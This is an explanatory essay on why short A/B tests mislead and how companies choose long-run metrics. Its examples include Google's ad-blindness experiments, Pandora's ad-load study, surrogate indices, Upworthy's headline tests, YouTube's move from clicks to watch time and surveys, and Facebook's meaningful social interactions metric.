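A two-week A/B test measures how people respond to a change while it is new to them. If Google shows more ads on its results page, people click on more ads the same day and revenue rises. But people who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop looking at them, and after some months revenue can be lower than before the change. The test correctly measured the first two weeks, but a manager who assumed the gain would last would make the wrong decision.

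### How Google measured learning to ignore ads

Google calls a lasting drop in people's tendency to click on ads "blindness" and a lasting rise "sightedness". Both are examples of user learning, a change in behaviour caused by past experience of a product rather than by the version currently on screen. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured user learning at Google.

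Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. The immediate effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and even small variations can hide the learning. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see version A. This is an A/A test, which checks the random assignment.
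2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group sees A and the other sees B.
3. In the post-period, both groups see A again. The pages are now the same, so any difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw during the treatment period.

The invented figures below give the share of ads that people click on. Version A shows 2 ads per search and version B shows 2.4 on average.

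| | Has seen A for months | Has seen B for months |
|---|---|---|
| Sees A today | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Sees B today | 4.6% | 4.05% |

If each click earns $1, 1,000 searches bring in $100 under version A (2,000 ads × 5.0%). Under version B, they bring in $110.40 at first (2,400 ads × 4.6%) but $97.20 after months (2,400 ads × 4.05%). The post-period click rates in the top row, 4.4% and 5.0%, show that learning has cut clicking by 12%.

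The post-period gives no result until the treatment has ended, so the researchers added another group that sees version B. They drew its members afresh every day from a large pool of people who otherwise see A. On any given day both B groups see the same page, but one has seen it for months and the other hardly ever. This lets Google compare the figures in the bottom row every day.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case clicking approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve:

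learning after time t = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L is the final change and k is the speed of learning, which was similar for all ten. In the example, L is −12%. If people complete half of their remaining learning each month, then after two weeks they have done 28% of the total and revenue is still about 7% higher than under version A. The gain disappears after a little over two months.

Google assigned browsers to the groups by their cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. People who delete their cookies drop out of such a study, so the results could be due to something unusual about people who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely, because ad quality predicted the changes in clicking and has no obvious connection with cookies. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind their article, reports that blindness and sightedness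 depend on the relevance of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, and on the quality of the pages the ads led to.

### What Google did about it

In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to people's satisfaction after they click. Past experience with ads had an especially strong effect on smartphone users' later clicks, and over two years Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50%. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the effect on the business as positive but give no revenue figures.

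Google (2023), in internal slides that became an exhibit in the American antitrust case against it, gives the long-term value of showing an ad as

LTV = bid × predicted click-through rate − β

The first part is the revenue Google expects from the ad now, and β is its "blindness" cost, the future revenue Google loses if the ad makes people less willing to click. An ad with a high bid can therefore lose to one with a lower bid that people find more useful.

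The slides also describe Melting Pot, a package of changes that raised the minimum an ad needed to appear, which sharply cut the number of ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first, but revenue per thousand searches recovered after several weeks and total revenue after several months. People also seemed to search about 0.4% more. A company that judged Melting Pot by two weeks of revenue would have rejected it. But higher minimums also raise the prices advertisers pay, so user learning may explain only part of the recovery.

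### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Pandora, an American internet radio service, interrupts its free music with audio ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned about 1.8 million people to each of nine levels of advertising and kept a control group of 18 million. The levels combined three, four or six breaks per hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break.

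Advertisers didn't fill every slot, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group with the fewest ads actually heard 2.7 per hour, and the group with the most heard 5.0. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

These differences grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off. In the first month or so, 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2%. By the end, the reduction was 0.7%. A one-month test would have correctly found that people dislike ads, but would have underestimated the loss of listening by a factor of about three.

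A company that underestimates how much extra ads reduce listening can mistake a loss of revenue for a gain. Suppose 10% more ad slots would raise revenue per hour of listening by only 0.5%, because advertisers leave most of the new slots empty. After a month, listening is down by 0.2%, so total revenue is up by about 0.3%. A year later, listening is down by 0.7%, and total revenue is down by about 0.2%.

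About 18% of the lost listening time came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or leaving altogether. Goli and colleagues suggest that something external, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long a person listens once the music is on. A team that measured only hours per active day would have missed most of the loss.

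Each additional ad per hour also raised the share of people paying $4.99 a month for the version without ads by about 0.14 percentage points. These people preferred paying to hearing the extra ads, but that does not make them better off than they were with fewer ads and no fee. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the number of subscriptions settled in less than six months but listening took more than a year to do so. A company that stopped such a test at six months would see the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

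### Fewer notifications, and the use of holdouts

A notification can bring someone back to an app today, so sending fewer usually looks bad in a short test. In an experiment lasting more than a year, Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, which Meta, Facebook's owner, published in 2022. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. One plausible explanation is that people pay more attention to notifications when fewer of them are useless.

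Meta has made similar changes at Instagram. Instagram's older system chose notifications by predicted click-through rate, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta replaced it with a model that estimates how much difference a notification makes, and sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement (Meta, 2022). *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes how penalising repetitive notifications reduced the number further, while the click-through rate rose. As with the modules on the MSN home page, a higher rate is only weak evidence that people were happier.

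To measure effects that take a year to appear, a company needs a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version for months. Facebook runs thousands of tests a day, and Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that its holdout group gets none of the changes being tested, so the company can measure their combined effect over time. Holdouts are expensive to maintain, and they require the company to withhold changes it may believe are improvements.

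Facebook has also run a long-term test of its protections against poor content. For one group of users, it removed some of the quality measures from the formula that ranked their feeds. Removing the measures that identified clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens. After two years the group was less active than other users.

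### How often the direction changes

Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that a change's long-run effect rarely has the opposite sign to its short-run effect. In 2012 Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant result had later become significant in the other direction, and found none. The experts thought that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting papers. They said reversals are more common in content quality, aggressive selling in games, and pricing.

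It is much more common for an effect to change in size. When Pinterest, an image-sharing site, introduced notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On social media, a change to how posts are ranked may take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies usually stop a test when the early results are clearly bad, so they rarely learn whether the change would have helped in the long run. Melting Pot lost revenue at first, and if Google had stopped then, it would not have learned that revenue would recover.

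### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

Companies cannot run every test for a year, so they estimate long-run effects from short-run metrics. Medical researchers call such early measures surrogates. For example, they can judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one prediction in *The Surrogate Index*.

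Let W be the version a person sees, S the short-run metrics, X what the company knew about the person beforehand, and Y the long-run outcome. The company first uses records of past users, whose long-run outcomes it already knows, to estimate the average outcome for people with given short-run metrics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This function is the surrogate index. The company then calculates the index for everyone in the new test and estimates the long-run effect as the difference between the two groups' averages.

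Suppose that past records give this formula for the number of days on which a person uses an app in the sixth month:

predicted days = 4 + 2 × (active days in week one) + 0.3 × (notifications opened in week one)

The company tests a version that sends more notifications. Active days in week one rise from 3 to 3.05, and notifications opened rise from 2 to 2.4. The predicted long-run effect is

2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22 days

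That is about 2% more than the 10.6 days the formula predicts for the control group.

Besides random assignment, the method relies on two assumptions. The key one is surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same background and the same short-run metrics S, the version they saw must make no further difference to the long-run outcome Y, so the new version's whole effect on Y must show up in S. The other assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between S and Y is the same among past users as among the people in the test.

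A company cannot check these assumptions with the method's own data, because the new test lacks Y and the past records lack W. Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-run results they already knew. Estimates from the first six quarters of data were close to the effect over nine years. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of such cases, showing which surrogates work for which kinds of programme.

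### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the extra notifications in the example irritate some people enough that they switch all notifications off in the second month, and this reduces use in the sixth month by an average of 0.5 days per person. The true effect is then 0.22 − 0.5, or −0.28 days. Later use fell even though both week-one metrics improved and both normally predict heavier use.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome but still harms the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. Irregular heart rhythms are associated with death from heart disease, and regulators approved a drug because it reduced them. In later trials, the drug increased cardiac deaths.

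The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible causes, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions for researchers to ask about a surrogate. One cause is harm that bypasses the surrogate, such as people switching off their notifications after the first week.

Another is confounding. People with a lot of free time may both open more notifications and keep using the app for longer. Past records then show a strong link between the two, but persuading a busy person to open more notifications won't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such confounding can make the index overestimate the long-run effect even if the short-run metrics capture everything the new version does.

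The remaining cause is that the treatment may improve the surrogate among people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose half of an app's users are newcomers, and each extra visit by a newcomer in week one leads to one more day of use later, while visits by established users have no such effect. If a new version adds two visits per established user and removes one per newcomer, average visits rise by 0.5, but average later use falls by 0.5 days.

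Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. In past data, people who click on an informative ad are more likely to buy the product. If a company uses clicks to predict purchases and then tests a clickbait ad, it will predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the prediction should reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

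### Choosing proxy metrics in practice

The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop preferred simple proxies to elaborate ones. They found it hard to beat an "autosurrogate", the short-run version of the long-run metric, such as using active days in the first week to predict active days in the sixth month. Managers want to know why a metric changed, and that is hard to explain when a prediction is built from dozens of variables.

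Netflix has published the most detailed check of whether early test results predict later ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares 63-day results with predictions made from 14 days of data using autosurrogates, which are early measurements of the outcome being predicted. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes a company would have launched based on the predictions, 79% would also have been launched based on the 63-day results. But a company relying on the predictions would have launched only 65% of the changes that the 63-day results supported.

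When most changes do nothing, a short test can match later results in most cases and still miss many of the successes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes produce a real gain at 63 days. A 14-day rule that finds 65 of them and wrongly picks 17 others matches the 63-day results for 948 changes, or about 95%, but misses 35 of the 100 gains. Even 63 days is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

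Past records are a risky basis for a surrogate. When Goli and colleagues analysed only Pandora's control group, as if there had been no experiment, one standard method overstated the effect of ads on listening by a factor of three. Heavy listeners use up the ads available to them and so hear fewer per hour, which makes ads seem to reduce listening more than they do. The analysis also implied that more ads reduce subscriptions, but in the experiment they increased them.

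The workshop's experts therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, by checking whether changes that raised the short-run metric also raised the long-run one. But the two metrics can appear linked even across experiments in which the new version did nothing, because a group that happens to contain more enthusiastic users will score higher on both. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting the users of each experiment into two halves, and measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. Few companies have enough long experiments to do this well.

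Surrogates can also fail when the product, or the purpose of a change to it, is different. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) considers a company that must decide before the current test has long-run results. A model trained on earlier users then works only if the current users are similar, the link between the short-run metrics and the long-run outcome is stable, and the treatments affect the short-run metrics in a similar way. Other research aims to relax or check the assumptions behind surrogates. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases with unobserved confounding, and *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails.

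Goodhart's law applies to surrogates as well. One participant in the workshop described a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but may no longer predict activity on day 60.

### Retention and habit

Even a perfect forecast of retention would predict only behaviour. In its slides, Google calls user learning a "user-centric quality metric", reasoning that changes in behaviour plausibly reflect people's experience. This is fairly convincing for ads, because people who have learned to ignore them have probably found them useless. It is less convincing for time spent in an app, which can rise because the app has become more useful or because opening it has become a habit.

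In Facebook's notification experiment, people who received fewer notifications may have spent more time on Facebook after a year because they trusted it to interrupt them only for good reasons, or because the remaining notifications were the ones most likely to start a long session of scrolling. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* says that the company predicts whether a person wants a notification partly from how many of that type they have clicked before, so a person who clicks out of habit will look like someone who wants more.

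The same applies to sessions per user at Bing, and to a surrogate index that predicts long-run days of use. Running the test for longer corrects for novelty and slow learning, but if a change strengthens a habit that people would rather not have, a longer test may show a larger gain. A company could ask both groups about their satisfaction at the end of a long holdout, but Cunningham and colleagues caution that changes to the ranking of posts seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

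## Headlines and YouTube, from clicks to watch time to surveys

A longer test doesn't help if a company is measuring the wrong thing. The company has to change the metric, as YouTube has done repeatedly. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then by minutes watched, and later added surveys asking viewers whether their time was well spent. The problem with clicks is clearest in news headlines, because researchers have published the records of thousands of headline tests.

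### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, an American website launched in 2012 to promote "stuff that matters", tested every article before promoting it. Writers prepared several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a line of text, and the site showed each visitor one of them at random. Editors followed the clicks on a dashboard and usually published the package that did best. By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined.

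In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran from January 2013 to April 2015. Upworthy showed the 150,817 packages in these tests about 538 million times, and people clicked 1.5% of the time.

One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. The winner, with a click-through rate of 1.10%, mentioned only that the writer had known which one she would pick and that "it still crushed me", so readers had to click to find out what the story was about. The loser, with a rate of 0.66%, mentioned the cartoons.

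Upworthy's editors often had too little data to pick a winner reliably. The average package was shown about 3,600 times. At a click-through rate of 1.5%, the standard error of the difference between two packages is about 0.29 percentage points, so one package's rate had to be almost 40% higher than another's to reach a z of 2. Editors also stopped a test whenever they felt they had seen enough, which favours packages that happen to be ahead at the time. The dashboard's "significance" score didn't prevent these errors, because it compared a package with earlier ones on the same page and didn't measure statistical significance.

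Researchers can learn more from the archive than from any single test because they can pool thousands of tests. But a scholar noticed that some tests had groups of unequal size. According to Matias (2024), the likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. From June 2013 to January 2014, the cache probably showed everyone the same package until the copy expired and then moved on to the next, so which package people saw depended on when they visited. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

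### Which words raised clicks

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative headlines attract more clicks. They had to register their predictions before seeing most of the data, which prevented them from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. Their main sample contained 22,743 tests with more than 370 million showings. After they removed tests that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 tests and 205 million showings remained.

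They used standard word lists to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". They then compared headlines for the same story, so that any greater interest in bad news would not distort the results. In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. A negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, far too little for Upworthy's editors to notice in one test.

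Robertson and colleagues also looked at words associated with four emotions. The table shows how much the odds of a click change when the proportion of such words rises by one standard deviation.

| Emotion | Predicted effect on clicks | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Increase | +0.7% |
| Fear | Increase | −0.7% |
| Joy | Decrease | −0.9% |
| Anger | Increase | No significant effect |

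The estimated effect of angry words on clicks was almost exactly zero, although a further test could not rule out a small effect in either direction. In an exploratory analysis of 24 blends of emotions, headlines that scored high on "outrage" got more clicks. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had not predicted it and some of 24 comparisons may look significant by chance. Headlines with more moral language got fewer clicks.

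Earlier research had linked anger and fear to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because clicking is private, while people who share an article also think about how they will look to others. Findings about what people share may therefore not hold for what they read.

Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers presumably came for something uplifting, but they clicked more on negative headlines. The click data don't show which preference the site should have served, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt.

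Clicks also became rarer over the life of the site. Readers may have learned to distrust this style of headline, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. But the audience changed and other publishers were copying the style, which could also have contributed. In 2015, Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley said, "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

### What Facebook's users said about clickbait

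Clickbait attracts clicks with a headline or image that withholds or misrepresents what people will find. Facebook had spread a lot of it because posts that attracted many clicks appeared higher in people's feeds and so attracted more. El-Arini and Tang (2014) reported in *News Feed FYI* that when the company asked people what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article.

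Their announcement doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the question, and people can easily approve of informative headlines in the abstract. But the survey and the clicks do not necessarily conflict, because people can tell from an informative headline whether they want the article, while they have to click on clickbait to find out.

Suppose Facebook shows 1,000 people an informative headline, and 10 click and eight of those are glad they did. It shows another 1,000 people a clickbait headline for the same article, and 16 click but only six are glad. The clickbait gets 60% more clicks, even though people would, on the whole, rather have seen the other headline.

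Facebook used the survey answers to justify looking at what people did after clicking, not to rank posts. If people usually came straight back from an article, or if many clicked but few liked or commented on it, Facebook took this as a sign of clickbait. These signals are better than clicks alone, but people also come straight back from a short article that answers their question. In the same announcement, El-Arini and Tang recommended a particular format for links partly because it got twice as many clicks.

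Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) said the change had helped but publishers were still relying on clickbait, and announced another update to reduce it. Facebook later made a much larger change, to a metric called meaningful social interactions, which had different aims and problems.

### Why YouTube replaced views with watch time

YouTube had a similar problem with video titles and thumbnails, the small preview images for videos. In early 2011 its engineers trained their recommendation system to maximise clicks, and views rose quickly. But according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, people often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any.

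Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, gave the example of someone looking for footage of a fight. The thumbnail showed a punch, but the video showed a man in his living room talking about it. The disappointed viewer tried another video and then another, and YouTube counted each attempt as a success. The Bing bug had also increased the number of queries by making people try again.

On 15 March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow said that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising. In October YouTube extended the change to its search results. It summarised the effect of its experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

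Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gave a less favourable account of the early results. It reported that average viewing per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen along with views. In its own announcements, YouTube said total viewing time increased immediately. Both accounts agree that people watched fewer videos but spent longer on each.

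Watch time also suited YouTube's business. People who watch for longer see more ads, and YouTube wanted to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. When it explained the change, YouTube took more viewing as a signal that people were "happier with the content they've found". It was still inferring satisfaction from behaviour, as it had with clicks, but with a better measure of behaviour.

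YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. Its *You know what's cool?* (2017) celebrated the milestone and described watch time as a better guide than views to whether people really enjoyed a video.

### How watch time entered the ranking model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described the system YouTube was using by then. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. Another scored each candidate, and YouTube showed the viewer those with the highest scores. The engineers wrote, in a passage quoted in The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction", and they used watch time instead.

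The score was an estimate of the watch time YouTube would gain by showing the video to that viewer once. To calculate it, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. An ordinary version would estimate the odds of a click, which are the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. YouTube's version weights each click by the time the person then spent watching, and gives each showing without a click a weight of one. If YouTube shows a video N times and k people click, watching for T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_k minutes, the odds become

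(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

The average watch time per showing is the same sum divided by N. Most showings don't lead to a click, so k is small compared with N and the two figures are nearly equal. The model outputs the logarithm of the odds, so the system applies the exponential function to get the expected watch time in minutes.

The invented figures below show how this changes the ranking of three videos that YouTube shows 1,000 times each.

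| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per showing | Weighted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight video with a misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Three-minute guide to fixing a bicycle | 60 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Two-hour compilation of funny clips | 20 | 60 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

The misleading video ranks first by clicks. Ranking by watch time moves it to last place, as YouTube wanted, but also puts the compilation far ahead of the bicycle guide, even though everyone who opened the guide watched all of it.

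Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes YouTube's engineers as saying that they constantly adjusted the ranking objective in response to live A/B tests, but that it generally remained a simple function of expected watch time per showing.

### Long videos and passive viewing

People tend to spend more minutes on longer videos whether or not they like them more. In the example, the bicycle guide could match the compilation only if 40% of the people who saw it clicked and watched to the end. In 2012 YouTube told video makers that longer videos would not automatically do better, because viewers might lose interest, and that it cared about the length of the whole viewing session. A short video could therefore earn credit for what people watched next. But a viewer who learns to fix a bicycle and leaves to do it ends the session, much as a searcher who reads an exchange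 rate leaves without clicking.

YouTube now considers the percentage of a video that people watch as well as the minutes. In an example from Search Engine Journal, a marketing news site, three minutes of a ten-minute video is more watch time than half of a five-minute video, but a smaller percentage (30% against 50%). According to YouTube's data, people tend to be more satisfied when they watch a larger share of a video, but some videos satisfy people who watch only the part they need. Percentages also favour short videos, which are easier to finish.

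Watch time can also rise because stopping takes effort. When autoplay starts the next video, a viewer who does nothing adds to the total, even if they are asleep. As with Amazon's Prime offer, accepting something is weak evidence of wanting it when refusing takes more effort.

In a 2021 article on YouTube's blog, Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He wrote that the company did not want people to regret the time they spent, so it had to measure more than watch time.

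### Predicting survey answers for people nobody asked

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five stars. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019, the company was also developing a metric called "quality watch time", although it hadn't settled how this would work.

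Most people never rate most videos, so YouTube has to estimate the missing answers. Goodrow described the procedure:

1. YouTube collects star ratings from the viewers who respond.
2. It trains a model to predict those ratings from other information it holds.
3. It uses the model to predict how every viewer would rate each video, including viewers who have never answered a survey.
4. It keeps some real answers out of the training and compares them with the predictions, to check that the model is accurate.

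*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that YouTube can use to predict both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The model contains several smaller networks, called experts, which are shared across all the predictions. For each prediction, a component called a gate sets how much weight each expert gets. The model can therefore use the same information about a video to predict clicks and likes while still treating them as different things.

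The system then combines the predictions into one score for each video. A simple version of such a score would be

score = w₁ × predicted minutes + w₂ × predicted satisfaction

The model can learn to predict watch time and satisfaction from data, but the data don't determine how much weight to give each. Someone at YouTube has to choose the weights or the metric used to tune them. If YouTube A/B tests different weights and picks the winner by watch time, it will tend to end up with weights that favour watch time.

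Kumthekar and colleagues also corrected for bias in the click data. A viewer may choose the video at the top of a list because it is at the top. Without the correction, the model would learn that people wanted whatever YouTube already ranked first.

Surveys do not remove the advantage of long videos if the company still counts minutes. Suppose 90% of the people who watched the bicycle guide would give it four or five stars, and 30% of those who watched the compilation would do the same. The guide satisfies 54 people and the compilation only six. But those six watched for an hour each, so the compilation gets 360 minutes of valued watch time, compared with 162 for the guide.

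The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Let S = 1 if a viewer would give four or five stars, R = 1 if the viewer answers the survey, and X stand for everything YouTube knows about the viewer and the video. The model learns the left-hand side of this equation, but YouTube needs the right-hand side:

P(S = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(S = 1 | X)

The two are equal only if, among viewers YouTube can't tell apart, those who answer the survey are as satisfied as those who don't. That may be false. Someone who regrets watching until two in the morning may close the app without answering, while a fan of the same video stays to give it five stars.

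Testing the model on survey answers kept out of its training can't reveal this problem, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. In the earlier example, where a survey measured 75% satisfaction although the true figure was 50%, a model trained on the replies would predict 75%, and the answers kept aside would match that prediction. Goodrow's article gives no response rate. YouTube could learn more by taking a random sample of viewers who ignored a survey and paying them to answer.

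### YouTube's position in 2025 and 2026

YouTube now presents satisfaction as its main aim. According to its help pages, the recommendation system aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, who oversees growth and discovery at YouTube, said the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do.

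In an interview that YouTube published on 1 September 2026, Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that YouTube doesn't want to assume "that all time is valuable", according to PPC Land, another marketing news site. His example was a viewer who keeps watching in the hope of a payoff that never comes. The weight YouTube gives each signal varies between people, and over time for the same person. Watch time may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where the buttons are easier to press.

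Some of Beaupré's examples show that it is hard to act on what viewers say. In surveys, people complained of seeing the same recommendation too often, so YouTube tested a limit of eight showings per video. Beaupré was cautious about such a limit because people sometimes click on a video after ignoring it many times. In one case, YouTube had recommended a creator's recent uploads 19 times to a viewer who hadn't noticed them.

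Beaupré also denied that YouTube pushes long videos. He said people watching on televisions want longer videos and don't want to pick up the remote every five or ten minutes to choose another. Longer videos benefit someone who wants to relax, but they also keep some people watching because choosing again takes effort. YouTube gave no figures to show how much viewing comes from each.

Viewing figures still matter a lot at YouTube. Beaupré said the company would not have launched larger thumbnails on its desktop home page if they had reduced viewership. Video makers can also run their own A/B tests of up to three titles or thumbnails, and the one with the most watch time wins, according to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*. This discourages misleading thumbnails, because people who leave at once add little watch time. But YouTube doesn't ask viewers in these tests whether the title was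 accurate or the video worthwhile.

Goodrow defended the older billion-hour goal in court in February 2026, when a young woman's lawyers accused YouTube and Meta of designing their products to be addictive. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports his testimony that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and that it would regard endless scrolling as a failure. The woman's lawyer showed jurors company documents describing engagement as a priority. In March the jury ordered Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, to pay her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal.

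### The dispute over recommendations and extremism

Critics have long accused YouTube's recommendations of leading people towards conspiracy theories and extreme politics because such videos keep them watching. Goodrow replied in 2021 that most viewers do not want "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules, and that the company had no evidence that these are more engaging on average than other videos. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Videos claiming that the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than others on the shape of the Earth.

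YouTube chooses videos separately for each person, so a video with a low average watch time can still be recommended. If it bores nearly everyone but holds the attention of a few, a system that predicts individual watch time will recommend it to those few. Surveys don't solve this either. Goodrow noted that people may be very satisfied with a flat-Earth video, which YouTube still doesn't want to recommend to them. YouTube uses human evaluators to identify such videos and trains a model on their judgements, which can take priority over both watch time and predicted satisfaction.

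YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. In the United States, this led to a 70% drop in the time people spent watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop shows that the ranking affected how much borderline material people watched, but not whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected people's accounts of YouTube recommendations they regretted. In its 2019 campaign, many people said they kept seeing unwanted videos after following YouTube's instructions for avoiding them. In its 2021 investigation, people said they did not feel in control of what YouTube showed them. These reports are good evidence that unwanted recommendations happen and that the controls can fail, but poor evidence of how often, because people with complaints are more likely to take part.

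Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded what a sample of Americans watched. Most viewing of extreme channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. They usually reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe to them.

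These findings are compatible with Mozilla's. People can regret a recommendation that has nothing to do with extremism, and an event that is rare for the average viewer can still produce many complaints on a site of YouTube's size. The tracking data suggest that YouTube does not commonly lead ordinary viewers to extreme channels, and they are stronger evidence on that question than volunteers' complaints.

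But Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos, so they can't show what the system did when it relied more heavily on watch time. Some of the subscribers they observed may have first found the channels through recommendations years earlier. YouTube also still recommends the channels to people who already subscribe, and many of those recommendations probably count as successes, whether measured by clicks, watch time or stated satisfaction.

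## Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric

While YouTube was adding surveys to watch time, Facebook tried to rely less on time spent. In January 2018 it began ranking posts in its News Feed, the stream people see when they open the site, by how much conversation they were likely to start. It called this metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. People can click on posts and spend time on the site without caring about anything they see, and Facebook hoped that a comment to a friend was better evidence that they had found something worthwhile.

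### What Facebook announced

Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, described the change in a company announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people wanted to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over posts from publishers and businesses, which would lose some of their audience. His examples of posts that would do well included a friend asking for advice and a news article "prompting lots of discussion". Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

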